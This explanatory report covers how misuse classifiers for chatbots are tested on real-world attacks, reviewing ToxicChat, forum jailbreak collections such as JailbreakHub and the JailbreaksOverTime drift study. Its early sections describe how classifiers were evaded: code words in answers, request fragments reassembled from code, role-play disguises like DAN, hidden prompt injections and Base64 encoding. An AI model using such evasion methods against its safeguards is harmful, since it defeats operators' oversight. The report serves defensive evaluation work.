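# Testing misuse classifiers on attacks collected from real use

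## What misuse classifiers do and how they are scored

A misuse classifier is a model or rule that labels text entering or leaving an AI system as harmful or as an attack, so that the operator can block it, log it or send it to a person for review. Most systems that need one are chatbots and agents built on large language models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but users find ways around the training, and a separate classifier catches some of what gets through. Vendors sell these classifiers as guardrails, guard models or detectors.

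People who rely on a classifier want to know what share of real attacks it catches. Published scores mostly measure performance on attacks that researchers wrote or generated for the test. Testing is needed to find out how well those scores carry over to attacks that people made for their own ends. This is difficult because a score depends on the threshold, the harmless traffic and the proportion of attacks in the test set, as well as on the attacks themselves.

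### Where a classifier sits and what it decides

A classifier can check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, the model's internal activity while it computes an answer, or the answer before it reaches the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, describes the trade-offs of each position. Checking the prompt saves computation because the model never runs on a blocked request, but a well-disguised request can look harmless. Checking the answer lets the classifier judge the harmful text itself, but adds a delay. Checking internal activity requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model usually lack. Classifiers also differ in how much text they judge at once. One that judges a whole session has at least a chance of catching an attack that a user spreads over many harmless-looking messages.

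*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a classifier's position affects what it catches. An earlier system at Anthropic used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers got past the first by scattering fragments of a request through a computer program and telling the model to reassemble them. They got past the second by having the model answer in code words, such as food flavourings for chemical reagents, which looked harmless to a classifier that received only the answer. The replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

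A harm policy, the operator's list of forbidden content, defines what counts as harmful. Anthropic's policy in these tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; a classifier for a children's app would have a very different list. Policies also differ on whether the classifier should catch harmful content or attempts to break the model's rules. A blunt request for something dangerous, for example, is harmful but not much of an attack. Two classifiers can reasonably disagree about an elaborate trick that ends in a harmless question, because it tries to break the model's rules without asking for anything harmful.

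### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and payloads

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its crime novels and has trained it never to reveal an ending. A reader tells the chatbot to play a librarian who hates secrets and then, in character, to name the murderer. This is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The request for the murderer's name is the payload, and the librarian role is the disguise. The reader could use the same disguise with other payloads, or send the same payload in another language, in an encoding, or in pieces.

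A prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user places in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take over the model's behaviour. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a page of book reviews in which the page's author has hidden a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to recommend the author's own novel. To catch this attack, a classifier has to screen the page as well as the prompt, and distinguish instructions aimed at the model from ordinary ones, such as the steps in a recipe or manual.

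A jailbreak does harm only when the classifier lets it pass and the model then complies. Wang and colleagues therefore report separately the share of attacks that pass the classifier and the share that also draw a harmful answer from the model. Researchers call the second share the attack success rate. An old jailbreak that every current model refuses can pass the classifier, and so count as a miss, without succeeding. A low attack success rate alone is therefore not evidence that the classifier caught many attacks.

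### Where test attacks come from

The sources of test attacks run roughly from the researcher's desk to the live service:

1. Researchers write them, usually working through a harm policy category by category.
2. Machines generate them. A program searches for a string of characters that defeats the model, or a language model rewrites a request until it gets through. Developers fill training sets the same way: for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open models wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording.
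3. Members of the public submit them to contests, where the organisers choose the target and the prize.
4. People post them on forums, to share a trick or show it off.
5. Web pages carry them, in text that the page's author planted for visiting AI systems.
6. Incident reports describe them, after an attack has done damage or a security team has noticed it.
7. Deployment logs record them as users typed them, clumsy failures included. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) draws its test sets for six new threats from production traffic in this way.

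Lab-constructed attacks are ones that researchers write or generate. Harvested attacks are ones that people made for their own purposes and someone else later collected from forums, web pages, incidents and logs. Contest attacks are neither, because outsiders make them for a goal that the organisers set.

The order is based on motive and setting, not difficulty. A machine-generated attack may be far harder to catch than anything in a week of logs. A collection of real attacks is also not necessarily a fair sample of all attacks. Forum posts over-represent attacks that someone thought worth sharing, and incident reports over-represent attacks that worked or were noticed.

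Most public test sets are closer to prompts written by researchers than to attacks collected from real use. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for language-model safety, found that most came from academia and that developers used only a small fraction of them, each developer in its own way. Many test sets also combine prompts from different sources. Wang and colleagues' set, for example, has 1,000 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, 600 machine-made conversations, and 100 harmful instructions that the team ran through six automated attack methods.

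### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A misuse classifier is scored on a test set of attacks and harmless inputs, each with a correct label. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags; the rest are misses, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). Recall depends only on the attacks in the set and the false positive rate only on the harmless inputs, but precision and F1 also depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs.

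Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. The effect can be drastic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast classifier for prompts, includes a test on 60 attacks of a type that breaks a harmful request into less conspicuous parts. At the default threshold of 0.25 the classifier flagged none of them. At 0.03 it flagged all 60. The attacks scored 0.05 on average, so the whole difference between total failure and total success lay in where the developers drew the line. (Sixty is also a small sample. A classifier that misses nearly 5% of such attacks could still catch 60 out of 60 by luck.)

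Operators tend to choose the threshold by first deciding how many harmless users they are willing to refuse, then accepting whatever recall results. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that their main classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Measuring rates this low takes a lot of harmless traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the older Anthropic system, reports 0.38% extra refusals in 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot, or about 19. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be only two or three flagged conversations in a sample of 5,000. Some flagged conversations may be real attacks, so the flag rate on live traffic will, if anything, overstate the false positive rate.

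AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, measures a classifier without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Much of the curve lies at false positive rates no operator would tolerate, so *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends computing the area only up to a tolerable rate. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss every attack in service if the attacks score above the harmless inputs but below the threshold in use.

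### Why rare attacks change the result

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is attacks. With base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so about one in twelve flagged prompts is an attack. The last row of the table shows the results for the same classifier on a benchmark of the same size in which half the prompts are attacks.

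| Attacks per 1,000,000 prompts | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% | 0.64 |
| 500,000 | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% | 0.97 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99% precision for a product whose alarms are wrong eleven times out of twelve once it is deployed.

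Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms. The 1,000 attacks per million in the table may well be too high for a narrow harm policy. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 500 exchanges per million in total, so it cannot have caught more than 500 attacks per million.

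F1, the score that many papers report first, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the test set. In *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) took a trained classifier and removed harmless apps from its test set until malware made up 90% instead of a realistic 10%. F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while recall did not change because the malware was the same. Test sets from real traffic have this problem too. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the defenders added harmless examples wherever production traffic supplied too few, so the F1 scores reflect the mix in the test sets, which may not match the mix in the service.

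### Precedents in computer security

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the most comprehensive comparison of intrusion detectors up to that time, funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Recorded traffic would have exposed private and sensitive data, so the laboratory synthesised both the attacks and the ordinary traffic around them. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown that the detectors would raise the same false alarms on this traffic as on real traffic. The mix of attacks also looked unrealistic, because the laboratory used 64 probes, in which an intruder only looks for a way in, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to seize full control of a machine, while in practice probes were by far the most common. McHugh accepted that these problems might not matter, but argued that the experimenters had to show that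 they didn't.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the harmless traffic in a test can greatly change a detector's score. They built a detector that seemed too simple to be expected to work. It examined a single byte of each connection request and raised an alarm at any value absent from its training data. The best version, which used one byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as good a result as those of the leading entries in the original contest. When they mixed traffic from a university server into the training and test data and left the attacks unchanged, it detected none. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, while the university's contained 24,924, so an unfamiliar address was enough to identify an attacker in the simulation.

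Malware researchers had the same experience with real samples. When Pendlebury and colleagues shuffled apps from three years together before splitting them into training and test sets, two well-known classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, with malware at 10% throughout, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Time alone can account for a large drop, and even retraining may not keep performance steady, according to the extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024).

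Arp and colleagues studied a subtler fault in Android datasets, which often take their harmless apps from Google Play and most of their malware from Chinese app stores. They trained two classifiers on such a mixture, then retrained them from scratch with the same harmless apps and malware from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for one and from 0.88 to 0.73 for the other. In one of the classifiers, Google Play's web address was among the features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so that classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be inherently harder to detect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A chatbot misuse classifier trained on lab-constructed attacks and real harmless chats may similarly learn to detect researchers' writing style.

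Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten such pitfalls in every paper, and unrepresentative data in 90% of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to study the list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To learn whether attacks collected from real use are harder to catch than ones built in a lab, an experimenter has to change only the origin of the attacks. Both tests need the same classifier, threshold, harm policy, language, payloads and harmless traffic, because a change in any of these can lower the score.

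The classifier includes any processing that comes before it. In *Reflex-Guard*, recall on requests in Base64, a standard encoding of text, was 100% with a decoding step in front and 7% without. The threshold must be the same in both tests, and the experimenter should set it beforehand on separate data, because tuning it on the test set makes the results look better than they are. If the harmless traffic is also the same, the false positive rate is identical in both tests, so only the two recall figures need comparing. Readers can then calculate the precision for any base rate they think is realistic.

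Harm policy causes trouble whenever one group labels the attacks and another builds the classifier, because the two groups may define harm differently. McHugh described this problem with probes. If a detector's designers treat a little probing as normal, the detector has not failed when it ignores a little probing, whatever the prober intended. Similarly, when a classifier for weapons questions passes a forum jailbreak written to get obscene fiction, that is not a miss, though a careless scorer would record one. Differences in language can also make scores misleading. A collection from live traffic may include many languages that the lab set lacks, and a fall in recall would then show a gap in language coverage that a translated lab set would have exposed just as well.

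The payload, or the request an attack carries, is the hardest part to hold fixed when comparing lab attacks with harvested ones. Lab sets typically put one list of requests through many disguises, while a harvested attack contains whatever request its author chose, which may be milder, vaguer or outside the policy. An experimenter can hold the payload fixed by replacing that request with one from the list, but then part of each harvested attack is no longer something an attacker wrote.

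## ToxicChat: toxicity detectors on real chatbot queries

*ToxicChat* (October 2023) was one of the earliest tests of misuse classifiers on real chatbot traffic, and it controlled few variables. Lin, Wang and colleagues labelled 10,166 queries that people had typed into a public chatbot and ran existing toxicity detectors on them. Two widely used moderation tools missed 88% and 97% of the toxic queries. Developers have since used the dataset as a benchmark, so there are also results for newer classifiers on the same queries.

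### How the researchers built the dataset

The chatbot was Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on conversations users had shared online. Its public demo carried a warning that visitors' messages might be released, and the researchers removed the personal details they found. They randomly sampled queries from 30 March to 12 April 2023 and kept only the first message of each conversation, so attacks that unfold over several messages are missing. They also dropped queries of fewer than three words and the few that were not in English.

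Four of the researchers labelled the queries. In a trial on 720 queries, they agreed 96% of the time and found 7.2% toxic. To avoid reading large numbers of harmless queries, they filtered the rest with Perspective, a commercial tool that scores the toxicity of online comments. They labelled any query that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it, which covered 4,668 of the first 7,599 queries. They then labelled another 2,756 by hand to enlarge the test set, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic queries the human labellers had missed. People labelled about 5,600 of the queries in the finished dataset.

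"Toxic" covers offensive language, sexism, hate speech and other undesired content, including a polite request to rank races by IQ. A second label marks jailbreaks, the only queries meant to get round a model's training. In the paper, 7.1% of the queries (about 720) are toxic and 1.75% (fewer than 180) are jailbreaks.

These figures differ slightly between releases. The release post by Lin and colleagues gives 7.18% for toxic queries and 1.78% for jailbreaks, alongside the same test results. After a new release in January 2024, *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reported 746 toxic queries (7.3%) and 204 jailbreaks (2.0%). The changes are too small to affect the main results, but scores from before and after January 2024 do not come from exactly the same test.

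### How much of the low recall was the threshold

Lin and colleagues split the dataset at random into training and test halves, then ran four existing detectors on the test half, which contained about 366 toxic queries. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 51 queries, 43 of them correctly (84.3% precision, 11.7% recall). Perspective flagged 11, 10 of them correctly (90.9% precision, 2.7% recall). A detector trained on tweets found 22.4% of the toxic queries. HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, found 77.3%, but it flagged nearly 90% of all queries, and its 6.3% precision was worse than random flagging would have achieved.

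The researchers ran the two commercial tools at the vendors' own settings, which were OpenAI's yes-or-no flag and a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective. Perspective was also used as the pre-filter, and its results there give an idea of how much the threshold mattered. At a cutoff of about 0.04, it caught 47 of the 48 toxic queries in the trial data, but it also flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones for people to check.

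OpenAI's tool improved in the same way. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, from January 2024, reports 69.9% recall and 54.8% precision for an updated version at a threshold of 0.02. The tool, the threshold and the dataset release had all changed, but the new threshold probably accounts for most of the improvement. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on any one threshold, and it rose only slightly, from 0.588 in *Llama Guard* (2023) to 0.631 on the model card.

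Lowering the threshold also flags more harmless queries. Hu and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool could catch 86% of the toxic queries if the operator accepted false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. Recall fell to 39% at a false positive rate of 1%, and to 6% at 0.1%. (The test half has 4,721 harmless queries, so the last figure depends on only four or five of them.) At false positive rates that operators of large services would tolerate, the tool missed most toxic queries.

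### Training the same model on different data

Lin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on each of six older datasets, on all six together, and on ToxicChat's training half. They ran each version five times and tested it on ToxicChat's test half. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
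| Tweets (HSTA) | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Text generated by GPT-3 (ToxiGen) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| Sentences from the web (RealToxicityPrompts) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Conversations with older chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
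| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Judging by the percentages, the test half had 86 jailbreaks, of which the combined model caught about four and the ToxicChat model about 72. A difference in thresholds cannot explain this gap, because the combined model also raised more false alarms, roughly 135 compared with 80 for the ToxicChat model.

The tweets and comments in the older datasets also come from real use, so the table doesn't prove that classifiers need such data. The older datasets differ from ToxicChat mainly in genre, since people on social media state opinions, while people talking to a chatbot ask for things, often politely. The model trained on ToxiGen, the only machine-written dataset, caught 80% of jailbreaks, almost as many as the ToxicChat model. Four fifths of the ToxiGen model's flags were false alarms, so the result is weak support for using it, but it also gives little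 reason to think that artificial text was the problem.

The gap in F1 also depends on the baseline. A model trained only on ConvAbuse, the older dataset closest in genre, did better than one trained on all six datasets together, and using it as the baseline shrinks the gap from 29 points to about 20. The film reviews may have made the combined training data less useful, since a model trained on them alone found no toxic queries.

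The ToxicChat model also had the advantage of training on queries from the same site and the same two weeks as the test set, labeled by the same four people. This probably helped most with jailbreaks, because users copy popular ones from one another and a random split can put near-identical copies in both the training and test sets. When Hu and colleagues prepared a different set of chat logs, they grouped similar prompts and kept each group on one side of the split. Lin and colleagues don't describe doing this. Copying might explain why their model found a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the toxic queries overall, although jailbreaks also tend to share a conspicuous style.

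The researchers also tested whether the chatbot's answers helped with detection, since a refusal or an obscene reply might indicate that a query is toxic. A RoBERTa model given only Vicuna's answers reached an F1 of 63.3 and detected 54.4% of jailbreaks. One given both the query and the answer reached an F1 of 72.6, which is within noise of the score for the model given only the query.

### What the pre-filter left out

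Perspective was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia, and its mistakes could carry over into the dataset. Toxic queries in the first batch were labelled non-toxic without human review if Perspective gave them a low enough score. The researchers estimated from their trial that this happened to one toxic query in 48. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 11%, and they chose the cutoff on the same trial data, so the estimate may be too low. Human labellers received the second batch unfiltered, which limits the effect of these errors. Any mislabelling would make the detectors look better than they were, especially Perspective, because the mislabelled queries are the ones it failed to detect.

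The filter also raised the share of harmful queries. Lin and colleagues scored detectors only on the queries that people had labelled, reasoning that the rest were almost certainly harmless. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses the same part of the January 2024 release, in which 362 of the 2,853 queries (12.7%) are harmful. Hu and colleagues used the whole test half, in which 7.1% of queries are harmful, so F1 scores from the two subsets are not comparable.

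Even the original paper may have reported results from more than one subset. HateBERT's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 4,500 queries, more than the human-labelled part of the test half contains, so at least that row must come from the whole half. The choice of subset doesn't affect recall, because every query that the filter removed is labelled non-toxic.

### How far two weeks of one demo represent real use

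Lin and colleagues acknowledged that logs from busier services such as ChatGPT would reflect users better, but they had no access to them. Results on another collection of real conversations give some idea of how much detection rates vary. Hu and colleagues hand-labelled prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a much larger release of conversations from the same group's chatbots. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's tool caught 82% of the toxic prompts there, compared with 39% on ToxicChat. Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, caught 68% and 50% respectively.

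OpenAI's tool gave a score above 0.5 to 71.5% of the toxic prompts in Hu and colleagues' LMSYS-Chat-1M sample, but to only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. They attribute the difference to ambiguity, though the way they selected and labelled their sample may have favoured obvious cases. Either way, a classifier's recall can differ by more than 40 points between two sets of real queries from closely related sources, so its score on ToxicChat is a poor guide to its score on another service's logs.

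### Scores of newer classifiers

Llama Guard's first version had an AUPRC of 0.945 on its developers' own test prompts, which came from data Anthropic had gathered for harmlessness research, and 0.626 on ToxicChat. This gap is not clear evidence that the classifier does worse on real use than on research data, because about half of the developers' prompts were unsafe, only about 7% of ToxicChat's queries are toxic, and AUPRC falls when positives are rarer. The developers' test set also shared its source and harm policy with the training data.

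By 2025 many more classifiers were available. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team and compares available classifiers on several sets of prompts. The table shows F1 on ToxicChat and on two sets from other sources. HarmBench is a list of harmful requests that researchers put together, and Aegis is a labelled set from Nvidia that draws partly on Anthropic's data.

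| Classifier | ToxicChat | HarmBench | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 97.2 | 67.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 72.9 | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 75.6 | 75.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 98.5 | 76.0 |

Llama Guard 4 does far worse on the real queries than on HarmBench, while ShieldGemma does better on the real queries. Part of this contrast is an artefact, because the HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so false alarms cannot lower a score there. Still, ShieldGemma's result suggests that the real queries are not simply harder.

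The two Qwen3Guard rows use the same model and prompts, so they show the effect of policy alone. The classifier labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching from strict to loose raises F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. The Qwen team concludes that ToxicChat's labels are more permissive. The team's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, but an operator with unlabelled traffic cannot choose a mode that way.

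Changing the language can lower a detector's score even more. When the Qwen team translated ToxicChat into Chinese, Qwen3Guard in loose mode lost four points, while NemoGuard fell from 75.6 to 51.0. The queries were the same apart from any translation errors.

Results from 2026 are similar. *Exstill* (2026) reports 83.1 for the 4B version of Qwen3Guard in its better mode, 74.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 50.9 for Llama Guard 4, all on the same items. The larger of the two classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reaches 84.5, but ToxicChat is the weakest of its seven benchmarks, and its average across all seven is 92.1. The two highest scores are far above the 42.7 of the RoBERTa model trained on six older datasets, but barely above the 82.2 that LMSYS reported in January 2024 for T5-large, an older and fairly small model fine-tuned on ToxicChat itself.

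Disagreement over labels may be lowering scores. In the original trial of 720 queries, only 52 were toxic, and the four researchers disagreed on about 28. They settled later conflicts through discussions that are not available to a classifier. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system that judges text against a written policy, and includes an audit of 270 ToxicChat items. Three people agreed unanimously to change 14.4% of the labels. They applied a different policy and reviewed cases where CourtGuard's verdict differed from the label, so the audit was bound to favour CourtGuard. The study also evaluated the chatbot's answers, whereas the original labels describe the users' queries. If a classifier marked a polite refusal to a toxic query as safe, the original labels would count that as a miss. This helps explain why most of the classifiers in the study had much lower recall on ToxicChat than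 elsewhere.

### Whether the classifiers had seen the data

A good score on ToxicChat is evidence of performance on unfamiliar real queries only if the classifier was not trained on ToxicChat. The early results meet this condition, since *Llama Guard* reports that neither its classifier nor the two commercial tools it tested had been trained on the dataset. The developers then fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat's training half, and its performance rose. With only 20% of that data, it matched a general-purpose model trained on all of it.

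Some later developers train on ToxicChat. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) lists 384 harmful ToxicChat prompts among its training data, the same as the number of toxic queries in the training half. The developers kept the datasets' training and test portions apart, which prevents a classifier from memorising the test answers, but it still trains on queries from the same site and fortnight and can learn the labellers' habits. The Qwen team describes 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic training samples without naming ToxicChat, so its score of 82.8 could mean that its classifier generalises widely or that it was trained on some similar data from the same source. The dataset has been free to download since 2023, so even a developer who deliberately left it out of the safety training might find it hard to show that the underlying language model had not been trained on it.

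## Ten months of jailbreaks from public forums

ToxicChat covers only two weeks, so it can't be used to measure whether a classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. Measuring that decline, known as drift, requires dated attacks. Most security benchmarks lack dates, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out, and splitting a single snapshot can't replace them. Chatbot providers have dated logs, but privacy restrictions keep outsiders from testing on them. Public forums are a substitute because people post jailbreaks there and the posts are dated.

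*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines two collections of forum jailbreaks into a dataset covering February to December 2023, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A version retrained every week on its own labels missed 0.3% over the whole period. The wording of the jailbreaks came from real users, but the researchers supplied nearly all the harmful requests and simulated the dates of about three quarters of the attacks.

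### JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub

JailbreakChat was a website that listed jailbreaks and let registered users vote them up or down. Most entries were templates with a placeholder where the reader could insert any request. Piet and colleagues call these jailbreaks universal because the same template works for many requests. The Internet Archive saved copies of the site throughout 2023, which record how each jailbreak's votes rose and fell.

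The second collection, JailbreakHub, is larger and more varied. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites (including JailbreakChat) and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the posters had tagged them that way, but they counted every prompt from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking. The same prompts are available on Hugging Face under the name TrustAIRLab, in snapshots from May and December 2023, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. Results on "TrustAIRLab" and "JailbreakHub" therefore come from the same source.

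Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 families. Most were small and lasted 42 days on average. The few large families lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. In the best-known of these, the user tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who can "do anything now". Variants of it appeared from January to October 2023. A classifier trained on one member of such a family has a good chance of recognising later ones.

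An attack can be posted long after it is first used. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked one another not to repost it in public, to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues also tested three existing safeguards on jailbreaks from the collection. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and two open tools lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. These results are poor partly because the tools and the test questions were based on different harm policies. The jailbreaks were paired with questions that GPT-4 had written about 13 topics in OpenAI's usage policy, including legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. A tool designed to flag hate, violence and sexual content would let many of those questions through with or without a jailbreak.

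### Simulating a stream of attacks from votes

Piet and colleagues wanted a stream of attacks like the one a chatbot provider would receive, in which popular jailbreaks turn up often and new ones displace old ones. They retrieved 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, dated 26 February to 27 December 2023. After they dropped jailbreaks that needed several messages or had no placeholder, 76 jailbreaks remained. Some days had several snapshots and others had none, so they interpolated vote counts linearly between snapshots and averaged them over each day.

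They then set each jailbreak's starting date to the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They treated this as the day it went viral and ignored its earlier votes.

From then on, the chance that someone would use a jailbreak depended on its votes. The researchers assumed two types of user. Novices want something that works and pick from the well-known jailbreaks. If vᵢ is the number of net votes for jailbreak i on a given day, a novice picks it with probability

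P(i) = max(vᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(vⱼ, 0).

Experienced users follow trends. If gᵢ is the rate at which the jailbreak is gaining net votes, an experienced user picks it with probability

P(i) = max(gᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(gⱼ, 0).

Suppose that three jailbreaks have 100, 60 and 40 net votes and are gaining 1, 1 and 8 a day. Novices pick them in proportion to net votes (50%, 30% and 20% of the time), and experienced users in proportion to daily gains (10%, 10% and 80%). The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw was equally likely to follow either rule, so the expected numbers here are three, two and five. The third jailbreak, the newest, already accounts for half of the day's expected attacks although it has the fewest votes.

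This produced 3,000 attacks. Two of the 76 jailbreaks never came up, so the attacks use only 74 templates, each about 40 times on average.

### Relabelling JailbreakHub and adding payloads

The JailbreakHub prompts needed much more work, since many were not universal or had no payload. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, more than twice the number in Shen and colleagues' count, perhaps because their set included reposts and revised versions. Removing duplicates left 2,674. A keyword search then excluded 1,036 long role-plays from the website FlowGPT, written to get sexually explicit stories. A search for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks found 318 candidates, of which 223 passed a manual check. The researchers read the remaining 1,320 prompts and found 643 more templates and 72 universal jailbreaks that already had a payload. After further cleaning,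 the collection contributed about 900 attacks.

Nearly all the jailbreaks from both collections were templates without a request, so the researchers added a different harmful question or instruction to each one. They took these from two research datasets and from the questions GPT-4 had written for Shen and colleagues.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat conversations over the same months, but some WildChat users had tried jailbreaks too. To find these, the researchers had Mistral, an open model, answer every prompt, then ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers. They read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused would have stayed among the harmless prompts.

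| Part of the dataset | Number | Wording | Payload | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakChat attacks | 3,000 | Harvested (74 templates) | Added by researchers | Simulated from votes |
| JailbreakHub templates | Up to 866 | Harvested | Added by researchers | Date of post |
| JailbreakHub attacks with payloads | Up to 72 | Harvested | Harvested | Date of post |
| Jailbreaks found in WildChat | 54 | Harvested | Harvested | Date of conversation |
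| Harmless WildChat prompts | 19,650 | Harvested | None | Date of conversation |

At most 126 of the attacks, about 3%, are complete attacks as someone wrote them.

One advantage of the added payloads is that they come from the same pool all year, so any drift in the results comes from the disguises or the harmless prompts. But they also give the classifier a clue that never goes out of date, because almost every attack contains a blatantly harmful request in the style of a research dataset, and few of the harmless prompts do. Using each payload only once stops the classifier from memorising particular requests, but it can still learn to recognise the type. This probably keeps recall higher late in the year, in which case attacks with real payloads would show more drift.

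The simulated dates may exaggerate the drift. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the simulated stream contains no text written after that month, and a jailbreak can appear in it as new long after people began using it. A deployed classifier could have learned from those earlier uses. Piet and colleagues also removed 18 JailbreakHub posts because their dates conflicted with the starting dates of matching JailbreakChat prompts, although such posts may be evidence that the jailbreaks were already circulating.

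### How much a fixed classifier declined

In their main experiment, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the rest of the period and 94.5% in the last month. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.0% and 97.5%.

Repeating the experiment ten times gave a margin of about two percentage points on the 95.8%, while the last month's figure comes from a single run. The difference between these two figures is therefore within the noise, but the overall fall from 99.8% to 94.5% is larger than the margin.

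Very few independent failures may be behind that fall. At ten a day, the last month has about 300 simulated attacks, plus some from JailbreakHub, so a miss rate of 5.5% means roughly 20 misses. Copies of one template differ only in their payloads, so a single popular jailbreak that the classifier failed to recognise could account for most of the misses.

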